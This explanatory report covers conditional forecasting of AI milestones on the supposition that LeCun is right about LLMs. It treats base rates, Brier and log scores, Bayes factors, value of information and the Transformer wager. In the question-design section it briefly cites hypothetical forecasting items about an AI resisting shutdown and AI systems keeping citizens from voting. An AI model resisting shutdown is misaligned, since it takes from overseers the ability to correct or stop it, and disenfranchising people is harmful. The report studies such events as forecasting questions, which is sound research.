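# Forecasting AI milestones on the supposition that a rival research approach is right: conditional questions, base rates and track records

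## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Researchers disagree about which technical approach will lead to AI more capable than today's. Conditional forecasting is one way to make that disagreement testable. A forecaster supposes that one side is right, then estimates what AI will be able to do by a given date. The question throughout this report is what AI should be able to do by the end of 2030 if Yann LeCun is right that large language models are a dead end.

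A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on LLMs. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist, and left in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, which pursues a different design. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) summarizes his view of LLMs as a "dead end", but that phrase is the reporter's, and LeCun's claim is narrower. He grants that LLMs are useful and even superhuman at translation and some coding, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, but he denies that they lead to human-level intelligence. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that he likes to contrast AI's ability to prove theorems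 with robots' continuing struggle to do household tasks that a 10-year-old does without training. His view is consistent with AI proving many more theorems, so a forecaster who supposes that he is right has no reason to predict stagnation.

At a World Economic Forum session in January 2025, he also put the "shelf life" of LLMs, as the central component of AI systems, at three to five years. He hoped that his own research would produce systems with some common sense in the same period. Fifteen months later, at Brown University, he was more cautious, saying that within five years people might at the very best be convinced that they were on a good path towards human intelligence, without having reached it. His statements imply that at the end of 2030 there will be no human-level AI and LLMs will have lost their central place. If his own research succeeds on schedule, there will also be machines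 that learn how the physical world works by watching it.

### From a claim to a forecast

In the question above, "LeCun is right" is the *condition*, written C. We forecast a *milestone*, written M, which is a dated, checkable AI achievement, such as a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A household robot milestone is more informative about LeCun's claim. Suppose M is that a robot completes at least eight of ten household chores, in a home where it has never operated and with no human steering it, by 31 December 2030.

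That sentence still leaves open who picks the chores and whether one success in five attempts counts. *Resolution criteria*, the written rules by which a judge decides whether the event has happened, have to settle such questions in advance. In 网易's *LeCun：AI 研究者应放弃四条技术路线，别把重点放在 LLM 上* (2026), a Chinese transcript of a talk he gave that November, LeCun objects to measuring intelligence by performance on fixed tasks, because developers can always train for the test. He would measure how quickly a machine learns a new task and what it can do with no extra training. To satisfy him, the judge would have to choose the chores only after the developers have finished training.

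A *conditional forecast* is the probability of M on the supposition that C holds:

P(M | C) = P(M and C) / P(C)

If a forecaster gives a 30% chance that LeCun is right and a 6% chance that he is right and the robot arrives, their forecast for the robot, conditional on LeCun being right, is 6/30, or 20%. Giving this forecast doesn't require believing that LeCun is right, so a firm believer in LLMs can also say 20%.

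A forecaster might arrive at the 20% by estimating how likely LeCun's alternative is to mature in time. C specifies that LLMs fall short, but not when anything better will work. Suppose the forecaster thinks that, if LeCun is right, his alternative has a 40% chance of maturing in time, and gives the robot a 35% chance if it does and 10% if it does not. Then P(M | C) is 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 10% = 20%. A loosely worded condition conflates being right that one method will fail with being right that another will succeed.

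A forecast also needs a starting point, the *base rate*, which is how often events of a given kind have happened. The *reference class* is the set of past cases used to calculate it. In an invented example, if four of twenty earlier research programmes had delivered a working product within five years of their founders' promise, the base rate would be 20%. Counting only robotics programmes, or only programmes with a billion dollars behind them, would be equally defensible but would give a different rate, so forecasters need to justify their choice of class.

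### How forecasters keep score

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives milestones a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them happen. Calibration alone shows limited skill, since a forecaster can achieve it by giving the right base rate every time, without distinguishing between cases. Forecasters therefore also use a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which they expect to score best by stating the probability they believe.

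The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80%:

- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 on each one. The rule rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, exactly when p = q.

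The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher, meaning closer to zero, is better. With natural logarithms and the same forecast of 80%:

- the event happens: ln 0.8 = −0.22
- the event does not happen: ln 0.2 = −1.61

The two rules penalize near-certain forecasts differently when they turn out wrong. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong scores 0.98 on the Brier rule, and one who says 99.9% scores 0.998, which is hardly any worse. On the log rule the same two errors score −4.6 and −6.9, and the penalty has no limit, which matters for anyone inclined to call a milestone impossible. Neither rule, as it stands, can score a conditional forecast if nobody ever establishes whether the condition was met.

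### The approaches in dispute

As of late 2026, the dominant approach is to scale LLMs. Developers enlarge the models, the data and the computing power, then add further training. Tsvi's *Do confident short timelines make sense?* is a written debate in which his opponent, who expects fast progress, says this further training has twice raised the limit on what models can do. A model that only imitates human text can at best match what people write in bulk. Training on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as good. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks raises it again. The model produces many chains of reasoning, a program checks the answers, and developers train the model further on the chains that led to correct answers. Developers also turn models into agents, which use tools and act over many steps. The best-known defenders of this approach run the companies that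 build these systems. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman has spoken of already slipping past human-level AI towards superintelligence.

A *rival approach* is a research programme whose supporters say the dominant one will not reach the goal. LeCun's is to build a *world model*, a system that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. A machine with such a model can plan by searching for a sequence of actions whose predicted result meets its goal. LeCun explains in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) why he thinks the LLM recipe does not carry over to video. An LLM can assign a probability to every possible next word because its vocabulary is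 finite, but nobody can do that for every possible next video frame, and most of a frame's detail is unpredictable anyway. His joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) therefore learns a compressed description of the scene that leaves out the unpredictable detail, and predicts within that description. The known hazard is "collapse", where the network gives every input the same description, which makes prediction trivial.

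LeCun supports this with a calculation he presented at the World Economic Forum session. An LLM trains on up to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, with about two megabytes a second reaching the visual cortex, which also comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes. He concludes that text alone will never be enough. But the calculation uses raw bytes, and much of what reaches the eye repeats from one moment to the next, so it is better evidence that video is plentiful than that text is insufficient.

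Fei-Fei Li, who co-founded World Labs in 2024, also defends world models. She calls the goal "spatial intelligence", according to CNIL's *From language models to world models*. The term "world model" covers more than one design. In the talk that 网易 carried, LeCun does not count a model that generates realistic video as a world model, so a forecaster who writes "world models succeed" into a condition has to decide whose definition to use.

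*Neurosymbolic* systems combine neural networks with explicit symbols, such as logical rules, program code and databases of facts. The neural part handles perception and guesswork, and the symbolic part supplies steps that a machine can check. For example, in Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024), a language model proposes extra lines and points for a geometry problem, and a deduction engine works out what follows from them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for such hybrids for decades. The line between these hybrids and the dominant LLM approach is blurry. LeCun told Manyika that LLM systems which generate many candidates and use a second network to choose among them are "no longer pure LLMs". Whether such a system's success counts for or against the LLM approach depends on the wording of the condition.

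The last family is inspired by brains, especially by the way animals keep learning throughout their lives. An LLM's weights normally stay fixed after release, and further training on new material can damage what it learned before. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, wants agents that learn continually from their own experience. Jeff Hawkins of Numenta wants to copy the way he believes the neocortex builds models of objects through movement and touch. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, is somewhere between the camps. Kahn reports that he told the Davos audience that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all human cognitive capabilities, may need "one or two more breakthroughs", and that he listed continual learning among the gaps. He put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50%, though not with models built exactly like today's.

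Someone can also doubt LLMs without backing any replacement. Tsvi thinks that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, that evolution found them through a very rich search, and that people have few of them so far.

### Who makes the forecasts

In surveys, researchers who publish at the main machine-learning conferences estimate when AI milestones will be reached. *Superforecasters* are generalists with a proven record of accuracy, mostly on short-range geopolitical questions. Prediction markets such as Polymarket let people trade on an outcome, and the price serves as a probability. The Metaculus platform pools forecasters' stated probabilities without trading. More recently, developers have built LLM-based systems that search the news, set out arguments and return a numerical forecast.

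Two projects combine several of these groups. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters estimated long-run risks and many nearer milestones, and tried to persuade one another. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), begun in 2025, is a repeated survey that collects AI forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs both, also works on conditional forecasts of policy and on "adversarial collaboration" about the future of AI, in which people who disagree examine their disagreement together, according to its *About FRI*. The groups' forecasting records are mixed.

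### Why anyone asks the conditional question

Disputes about methods can go on indefinitely. Tsvi estimates that his opponent gives around a 50% chance of rapidly self-improving general AI by 2029, and complains that people with such views rarely spell out the steps that lead there. Dated conditional forecasts offer a way to settle such disputes. Each side states what it expects if its own premise is right and what it expects if the other side's is, and some later event will then count against one of them.

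The *Bayes factor* is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. The household robot example put C at 30% and P(M | C) at 20%. Suppose the forecaster also gives the robot a 50% chance if LeCun is wrong. If 2030 ends with no such robot, the Bayes factor in LeCun's favour is 80/50, or 1.6, and the forecaster's probability that he is right rises from 30% to about 41%. If the robot arrives, that probability falls to about 15%. The *value of information* (VOI) of a question is how much a forecaster expects its answer to change their forecast on another question. Here the VOI is about 13 percentage points, which is the average size of the two changes, weighted by their probabilities.

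A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger disputed question. Whether this robot arrives is a middling crux, because LeCun also expects capable robots if world models work, so its arrival would not refute him. A milestone that required an LLM to control the robot would test his view more strongly, because a robot controlled by a world model instead would not qualify.

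Conditional forecasts are also useful for planning. A health ministry that is confident in LLMs might assume a 50% chance of domestic robots when it designs elderly care for 2031. If the conditional forecast is 20% should that confidence be misplaced, that may be reason enough to keep training care workers. If it were 45%, the ministry could plan without settling whether LLMs are the right approach. Similarly, Tsvi worries that efforts to reduce existential risk rely too much on plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years, and too little on plans that would help if it takes longer.

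## What it means to suppose that the other side is right

In the 20% forecast for the household robot, "LeCun is right" meant that LLMs will fall short of human-level intelligence. People also use the phrase for at least three other claims, each of which leads to a different forecast for the robot.

### Four claims behind "is right"

LeCun claims that LLMs, the dominant approach, will stall below human-level intelligence. The level matters as much as the stalling, because someone who thought LLMs would stall at today's abilities would forecast much less for 2030. LeCun's claim could also be true even if world models don't work, which is partly why the forecast was only 20%.

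A forecaster can more easily check whether a rival system beats LLMs on a recognised test. A world model could do that in 2027 while LLMs kept improving, and robot builders would then have two good methods to choose from. Suppose that after such a win the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that LLMs stall, and gives the robot a 28% chance if they do and 60% if they don't. The forecast is then 44%, the average of the two.

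"Right" can also mean that developers will build the first human-level system the rival way. This claim sets no date, so LeCun could be right even if the system arrives in 2045 and the robots of 2030 are still poor. If the system has a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and the robot milestone has a 90% chance in that case and a 20% chance otherwise, the forecast for the milestone is 27%.

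The weakest claim is that the rival approach would work if somebody funded it properly. That could be true even if nobody ever funds it, and LLMs might succeed anyway. Without supposing that either side is right, the forecaster puts the robot's chance at 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 50% = 41%. If the money has a one-in-five chance of coming in time and would raise the robot's chance to 60%, the forecast becomes 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 41%, or about 45%.

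| What "LeCun is right" means | Chance of the robot by the end of 2030 (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| LLMs stall below human level | 20% |
| A world model beats LLMs on a recognised test | 44% |
| The first human-level system is a world model | 27% |
| World models would work if funded | 45% |

The same forecaster, supposing that LeCun is right, may therefore move down from 41% or slightly up, depending on the wording.

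Prediction markets on the Transformer, the neural-network design behind almost all current LLMs, show a similar spread. In December 2025, Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* stood at 97% ("SOTA" means state of the art). Two months later, Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* stood at 44%. The figures are rough, because different people set the two prices and they traded with play money. But someone can consistently be nearly sure that Transformers lead today and doubt that they will reach AGI first.

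### Learning that a claim is true, and imagining it made true

Philosophers distinguish two ways of supposing something. The standard illustration is a pair of sentences from the philosopher Ernest Adams (1970):

- If Oswald did not kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald had not killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

Almost everybody accepts the sentence with "did", because somebody killed Kennedy. The sentence with "would have" is true only if another assassin was ready to act, and most people reject it.

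*Indicative supposition* treats the claim as new information. Frank Ramsey described it in 1929: two people arguing over "if p, will q?" add p hypothetically to what they know and then argue about q. The conditional probability P(M | C) measures the resulting degree of belief. *Subjunctive supposition* imagines the world changed just enough to make the claim true, leaving everything else as unchanged as possible. In 1976 David Lewis gave it a probabilistic form, which he called imaging, that moves the probability of each possible world to the most similar world in which the supposition holds.

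Supposing that labs adopt an approach can give a very different answer from supposing that the approach works. Let A be the event that the leading labs move most of their research to world models by 2028, and let W be the claim that world models work at scale. In this invented example, the forecaster gives W a 20% chance. The labs have a 40% chance of switching if W is true and a 5% chance if it is false, because if world models work, the labs would see promising results before switching. Once the labs have switched, the robot milestone has a 60% chance if W is true and a 15% chance if it is false.

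If the forecaster *learns* that the labs have switched, W becomes more probable:

P(W | A) = (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.08 / 0.12 = 2/3

P(M | A) = 2/3 × 60% + 1/3 × 15% = 45%

If the forecaster *imagines* that somebody made the labs switch, W keeps its original 20%:

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 15% = 24%

An investor who reads in 2028 that the labs have switched to world models should use the 45% estimate. A government deciding whether to pay the labs to switch should use the 24% estimate, because a switch it paid for would not be evidence that world models work.

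"If LeCun is right" calls for an indicative supposition, because whether LLMs can reach human-level intelligence is a fact about the technology that nobody yet knows and no lab can decide. "If the labs adopted his approach" is a subjunctive supposition about policy.

Supposing that LeCun is right means keeping every observation made so far, so the forecaster needs to estimate P(M | C, E), the probability of the milestone M given his claim C and all the evidence to date, E. A believer in LLMs may easily think that if LeCun were right, chatbots would never have become this good, and then forecast for an imaginary world with worse chatbots. A forecast for 2030 that falls below what LLMs can already do doesn't account for E.

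"World models would work if funded" combines the two kinds of supposition. The forecaster supposes indicatively, as if learning a fact, that world models would work if someone funded them. This raised the robot forecast only from 41% to 45%, because knowing that they would work if funded doesn't mean that they will be funded.

### What has to change once the premise is granted

If a believer in LLMs supposes that the other side is right, the observations stay the same, but the believer must have misread some of them. The Decoder reports a debate in which LeCun and Adam Brown, a physicist and Google researcher, drew opposite conclusions from much the same evidence. Brown pointed out that LLMs solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and that researchers had found circuits for mathematics inside the models that nobody had programmed. He saw no sign that progress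 was levelling off. LeCun answered that no robot could yet clear the dinner table or fill the dishwasher.

If LeCun is right, Brown's observations are still true, so the forecaster needs to explain why they don't point towards human-level intelligence. LeCun's own explanation is that language and mathematics consist of discrete symbols and the physical world doesn't, so success with symbols is little evidence of success at physical tasks such as kitchen work. On that explanation, mathematics and programming should keep advancing quickly up to 2030 while household robots lag. LeCun also complains that developers train for the test. If that is the explanation, LLMs should also do badly on new kinds of mathematics problem, and a forecaster should give future mathematics milestones lower probabilities too. Supposing that LeCun is right doesn't settle which explanation is correct, so a careful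 forecaster gives each a weight.

A forecaster who supposes that the other side is right can keep their other beliefs. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* accepts for the sake of argument that LLMs can never become AGI, then discusses how long the delay would be. The post keeps its author's other beliefs, such as that the number of AI researchers is growing fast and that the labs already own enormous computing power. Five years passed between the invention of the Transformer and ChatGPT, but most of that time was spent scaling up, which the labs wouldn't have to repeat. The post ends by giving a 25% chance that a suitable new approach appears within three to five years. So AGI would still be possible by the early 2030s even if the sceptics were completely right about LLMs.

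This is the right way to proceed, and most of the beliefs it keeps are independent of the dispute, but at least one isn't. According to the post, a new approach should start "wherever LLMs stop working, going at the same rate". That assumes LLMs will have made progress towards AGI before stalling, whereas LeCun thinks they are heading somewhere else. If he is right, a machine that learns from video might begin far behind LLMs on every written test. Funding may not be independent either, since investors who had paid for data centres to run LLMs might be slow to fund the next idea. For each belief, the forecaster has to ask whether learning C would change it.

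The opponent's other beliefs also gain some credibility, and Bayes' rule says how much. Say that the forecaster gives a 25% chance that LeCun understands the field unusually well. If he does, there is a 60% chance that he is right about LLMs, and if he doesn't, there is a 20% chance that he is right anyway:

0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%

That is the 30% from the household robot example. Half of it comes from the case in which he understands the field well, so learning that he is right about LLMs raises the chance that he understands it well from 25% to 50%. He also believes that his own alternative will mature in time. The forecaster might give this a 60% chance if he understands the field well and 20% if he doesn't. Learning that he is right about LLMs would then raise its probability from 30% to 40%, which could be where the 40% in the earlier calculation came from.

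The rise is modest, and the forecaster is still far from adopting LeCun's own probabilities. A forecaster who shared his early optimism about his own research, and put the chance of his alternative maturing in time at 90%, would give the robot 0.9 × 35% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 33% instead of 20%. The 33% is an estimate of what LeCun expects, while the 20% is what the forecaster expects if LeCun is right about LLMs but may be wrong about what replaces them. The forecaster allows for that error because founders who are right about a rival's weakness can still be far too hopeful about their own product.

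Both estimates go wrong if the forecaster has misunderstood the opponent. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a check, the *ideological Turing test*. A person answers questions as though they held the opposing view, and judges who do hold it try to tell those answers from the answers of real believers. A defender of LLMs could write LeCun's expectations for 2030 and mix them with statements by researchers at AMI Labs. The judges would probably recognize an entry as fake if it predicted that LLMs will stop improving at mathematics.

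Someone can pass the test by describing the opponent's view without having worked out what follows if one part of it is true, and judges may be won over by familiar phrases. Bluffing is harder if the defender has to guess LeCun's probability for each milestone before LeCun states his own.

### A condition that a judge could check

*Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, gives a 21% chance that a world model will beat the most capable LLMs of the day on a recognised benchmark before 2028. The post's author admits to believing in LLMs and suspects that this may be the main reason AMI ranks last among the AI start-ups compared.

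Several things have to happen together for the answer to be yes:

- AMI itself releases a system.
- The comparison is with frontier LLMs and not with other world models.
- The benchmark is widely recognised, or somebody independent verifies the result.
- AMI's system wins, by the end of 2027.

The release alone is doubtful. AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, but by that summer it had published only theoretical papers on JEPA and no model that others could try. FutureSearch's median date for a first public product, model or programming interface is March 2028, with about 40% of the probability falling in 2027. Dividing its 21% chance of a verified win over the best LLMs by that 40% gives a little over 50%, so its figures imply roughly even odds of a win if AMI releases anything in time. That seems generous, since AMI's chief executive calls world models complementary to LLMs and the company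 may not want to stage such a contest. The odds are less strange given that any recognised benchmark will do. FutureSearch expects any win to come where LLMs are weak, in predicting movement, planning from video or reasoning about physical objects.

The condition also leaves out much of what people mean by "LeCun is right". The headline question is about "a world model", but the detailed criteria require one from AMI, so a win by Google DeepMind's Genie wouldn't count. A private success wouldn't count either, such as a healthcare system that AMI builds under its exclusive partnership with Nabla. And LLMs could lose a contest in video planning and still reach human-level intelligence by another route.

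The deadline is also a problem. According to FutureSearch, LeCun has indicated that there may be no product for about five years, so he would roughly predict that AMI won't win by the end of 2027. A forecaster might put the chance of a win at 30% if he is right about LLMs and 17% if he is wrong. With a 30% probability that he is right, these average out at FutureSearch's 21%. If AMI doesn't win, that probability falls only to 27%, while a win would raise it to 43%. A judge can settle this question in January 2028, which is a great advantage over "LLMs stall", but the more likely answer, no win, will hardly change anyone's mind.

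### The wager on Transformers

Two researchers agreed on another checkable condition in 2022. Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, bet Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech that Transformers would still dominate on 1 January 2027. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like" model holds the best results on most benchmarked language tasks on that date.

The dispute is about *attention*, the Transformer's central mechanism, which compares each word with the words before it to determine which of them matter. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A recurrent network processes the words in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, which takes less computation for long texts but loses detail. Rush had become interested in S4, a "state-space" model that is more like a recurrent network than a Transformer.

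That October, Rush told Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*, that he expected to lose the bet. He had taken the "No" side out of optimism that a small lab could still invent something radically new. But training a very large model means planning years ahead, so he thought companies would avoid risky design changes even if a better design existed. He also thought chip makers would build hardware to suit Transformers, which would entrench the design further. He called the wager as much a bet about the sociology of science as about language processing. Frankle could therefore win even if Transformers were not the best design, just as world models could be sound in principle but never get funded.

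Forecasters disagreed about the wager more than its wording seems to justify. Manifold's price for Frankle's side was 64% in April 2026. Metaculus (2024) asks almost the same question about "transformer models" for the same date, and its forecast from 19 forecasters was 98% in November 2025. If anything, the wager should have had the higher figure, since "Transformer-like" covers more designs than "transformer". Thin trading may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is doubt about how Rush and Frankle would classify borderline designs. Traders asked about mixtures of experts, in which only some parts of the network handle each word, and about hybrids such as Jamba. One trader reported Rush as saying that a mixture of experts counts as a Transformer if the experts are Transformers. Rush told Potts that he wasn't sure about a diffusion model built mostly from attention layers and would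 have to discuss it with Frankle.

The wager was still open on 5 December 2026, with less than four weeks to run, and Frankle looks very likely to win. The best challenger with a published design is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes a model of 2.8 trillion parameters that combines a compressed form of ordinary attention with Kimi Delta Attention, a cheaper variant that works much like a recurrent network. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, is the same model with further training, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. In October it scored 55 on the index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, as Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported. By 3 December it was 93 days behind the best proprietary models, by the reckoning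 of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

K3.1 Pro doesn't lead, so the result wouldn't change even if Rush and Frankle decided that it is not Transformer-like. The designs of the leading models could still change the result, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish them in full. Rush's prediction that he would lose has held up well, but his reason for it is weaker now that Moonshot has risked an unusual design on a very large model.

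### When the winner is a hybrid

Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) says that hybrids of attention and recurrence can match or beat Transformers on standard benchmarks. If a hybrid led every benchmark table on 1 January, Frankle could cite its attention layers in support of his side, and Rush could cite its recurrent layers in support of his.

The two Manifold questions on Transformers deal with this differently. Under Manifold's AGI question, a model is a Transformer if it passes information between words mainly through attention, including "linear attention", the family to which Kimi Delta Attention belongs. K3 is a Transformer by that rule. Manifold's question about 2026 requires the new design to differ from Transformers at least as much as Transformers differ from recurrent networks, and Transformers win if the result is too close to call. Both rules favour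 Transformers, which is reasonable for judging whether a radically different design has taken over, but makes them less suitable for judging whether the rival researchers were partly right.

Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, compare the word-by-word predictions of two openly published Ai2 models, the Transformer Olmo 3 and its counterpart Olmo Hybrid, which helps show what each type of layer contributes. In theory, recurrent layers make up for the Transformer's weakness at tracking a changing situation. If the hybrid's advantage is concentrated on words that require such tracking, the advocates of recurrence were right about the mechanism, even if they lose the bet.

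The same difficulty arises with LLMs and world models, where it is more serious. A hybrid system could show that LLMs are necessary but not sufficient. The first robot to pass the household test might use an LLM to understand the request and plan the order of the chores, and a JEPA world model to predict what will happen when it lifts a wet plate. Engineers could remove each part in turn. If the robot fails without the world model, LeCun was right that LLMs are not enough. If it also fails without the LLM, LLMs were not a dead end, and people who expected them to be part of the answer were right too.

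In another invented example, a forecaster gives a 50% chance that the first human-level system will be an LLM without a separate world model, 35% that it will combine the two, and 15% that it will be a world model without an LLM. The probability that LeCun is right is then either 15% or 50%, depending on who gets credit for the combination. He has an incentive to claim it, and his narrow definition of a "pure" LLM gives him some grounds. By that definition, several of today's leading systems might count in his favour. His opponents can equally stretch "LLM" to cover any system that contains a language model.

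Astral Codex Ten treats the disagreement as a matter of degree, picturing AI methods as a family tree and asking how recent an ancestor AGI will share with LLMs. LeCun expects both to descend from deep learning, whereas Marcus expects AGI to also need something from outside it. For a forecast with a deadline, though, it is simplest to treat a combination of the two approaches as a third outcome and estimate the chance of reaching the milestone under each of the three. AMI's own chief executive describes the approaches as complementary, so the company may well end up selling a combination.

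## Building the questions and finding those that separate the views

A forecaster who wants only two cases, LeCun right and LeCun wrong, has to decide which case includes a system that combines an LLM with a world model. Here C is the claim that LLMs alone will stall below human-level intelligence, so C is true if the combination reaches that level and LLMs alone do not. The wording of C then has to stay fixed, because every later forecast depends on it.

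The next step is to list milestones that the two views predict differently. LeCun thinks that skill with symbols doesn't carry over to the physical world, so he and his opponents might disagree about when a robot will be able to work in an unfamiliar kitchen, but not about when an AI will produce a new mathematical proof.

### Writing a question that a judge can settle

In *Conditional Trees*, a study of AI risk, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts for ideas and left the exact wording to a separate team. One expert imagined a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of control over their own lives. The team turned this into five measurable events, any one of which would count as the warning shot if it happened by 2030. In one, AI systems prevent at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

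The writers considered several versions of each idea. They looked for cases where the answer would technically be yes even though the expert's fear had not come true, and cases where the fear had come true but the answer would be no. They also considered how easily a judge could decide the answer and how much a forecaster would have to keep in mind. They adjusted thresholds so that neither answer was almost certain. Asking whether a robot will do every chore in every home by 2030 would teach forecasters little because the answer is almost certainly no, and asking whether one will wipe a table in a laboratory has the same problem because the answer is almost certainly yes.

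The two camps can interpret even a carefully worded question differently. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of a question about whether an AI will resist being shut down. People who fear AI may picture a system that defies governments, while people who don't may picture a trivial incident that happens to meet the criteria. Similarly, when supposing that the household robot passes, a believer in LLMs may picture a machine that could work anywhere, while LeCun may picture one that barely passed in a tidy flat. If the judge picks the homes at random, the two pictures can't differ as much.

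### Four probabilities that have to agree

The forecaster now estimates P(C), P(M | C), P(M | not C) and, separately, P(M). The fourth number follows from the other three by the *law of total probability*:

P(M) = P(C) × P(M | C) + P(not C) × P(M | not C)

Suppose that Ben trusts LLMs more than the forecaster in the earlier household robot example did. He gives LeCun a 20% chance of being right, and gives the robot a 30% chance if LeCun is right and 70% if he is wrong:

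P(M) = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62

If Ben had separately put the robot's overall chance at 50%, at least one of his numbers would have to change. He could lower the robot's chance, assuming LeCun is wrong, from 70% to 55%, or raise the chance that LeCun is right from 20% to 50%. The second change is much larger, so he would probably prefer the first.

Experienced forecasters make such mistakes too. McCaslin and colleagues report that their forecasters often started with conditional forecasts that implied two events together were more likely than one of them alone. For example, someone might put extinction at 1%, a warning sign at 20%, and extinction if that sign appears at 10%. The last two numbers imply at least a 2% chance of extinction. The survey software prompted people to revise such answers. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 incoherent forecasts, about 2% of their total.

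In their main surveys, both teams asked how likely extinction would be if an event happened, but not how likely it would be if the event didn't happen. They calculated that figure from the other three: the probability of extinction, the probability of the event, and the probability of extinction if the event happened. This saves time, but a mistake shows up only when the calculated probability is impossible. Asking for all four numbers gives a stricter check.

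Once the numbers agree, *Bayes' rule* shows what Ben should conclude about LeCun in 2030:

- the robot arrives: P(C | M) = (0.2 × 0.3) / 0.62 ≈ 0.10
- the robot doesn't arrive: P(C | not M) = (0.2 × 0.7) / 0.38 ≈ 0.37

So even if the robot doesn't arrive, Ben will still think LeCun is probably wrong. He had put a 30% chance on it not arriving even if LLMs were on course for human-level intelligence.

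### How much an answer is worth

The VOI of the robot question for Ben, again measured in percentage points, is about 13. But percentage points are a poor measure for rare events, because a rise from 0.1% to 1.1% counts the same as a rise from 30% to 31%.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran both studies, therefore uses a logarithmic version. Write U for the large question that people ultimately care about and Q for the nearer question that might inform it. The appendix to McCaslin and colleagues' report defines

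VOI = P(Q) × KL[P(U | Q) ‖ P(U)] + P(not Q) × KL[P(U | not Q) ‖ P(U)]

KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one probability p is from another probability q:

KL[p ‖ q] = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

It equals the improvement in log score that someone expects from stating p instead of q when p is correct. VOI is therefore the improvement a forecaster expects in their log score on U from learning the answer to Q.

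The most valuable thing anybody could learn is the answer to U itself. Its value is the *entropy* of U, a measure of the forecaster's present uncertainty:

H(U) = −P(U) log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) log(1 − P(U))

The standardised version, VOI / H(U), is the share of that uncertainty the answer to Q is expected to remove. For Ben, U is "LeCun is right" and Q is the robot question. With natural logarithms, his VOI is 0.62 × 0.039 + 0.38 × 0.076 = 0.053 and his entropy is 0.500, so he expects the answer to remove about 11% of his uncertainty.

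The same calculation can rank a list of milestones. These are more of Ben's invented forecasts:

| Milestone by the end of 2030 | Chance if LeCun is right | Chance if he is wrong | P(LeCun is right) if it arrives | P(LeCun is right) if it doesn't | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI proves another famous conjecture | 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| A robot does eight of ten chores in an unfamiliar home | 30% | 70% | 10% | 37% | 11% |
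| The same, with an LLM in control and no separate world model | 5% | 50% | 2% | 32% | 17% |
| Half the homes in some country have such a robot | 0.1% | 2% | 1% | 20% | 0.6% |

If the question requires that an LLM control the robot, a judge needs to know how the robot works, and its maker might not disclose that. Robots in half of a country's homes would almost refute LeCun's view, but Ben thinks this is so unlikely that he expects to learn very little from asking about it. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags" when they would sharply raise a forecast of risk. They are worth watching for, but they seldom resolve a disagreement.

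### Where better questions come from

McCaslin and colleagues wanted to know whether interviews would produce more informative questions than forecasting platforms do. They interviewed 21 specialists, mostly in AI risk, and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Their U was whether AI will cause human extinction (a fall in population below 5,000) by 2100. Each interviewee estimated that probability, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change the estimate a lot. Usually the interviewer asked for a chain of such events at three successive dates, which gives a *conditional tree*. The researchers promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

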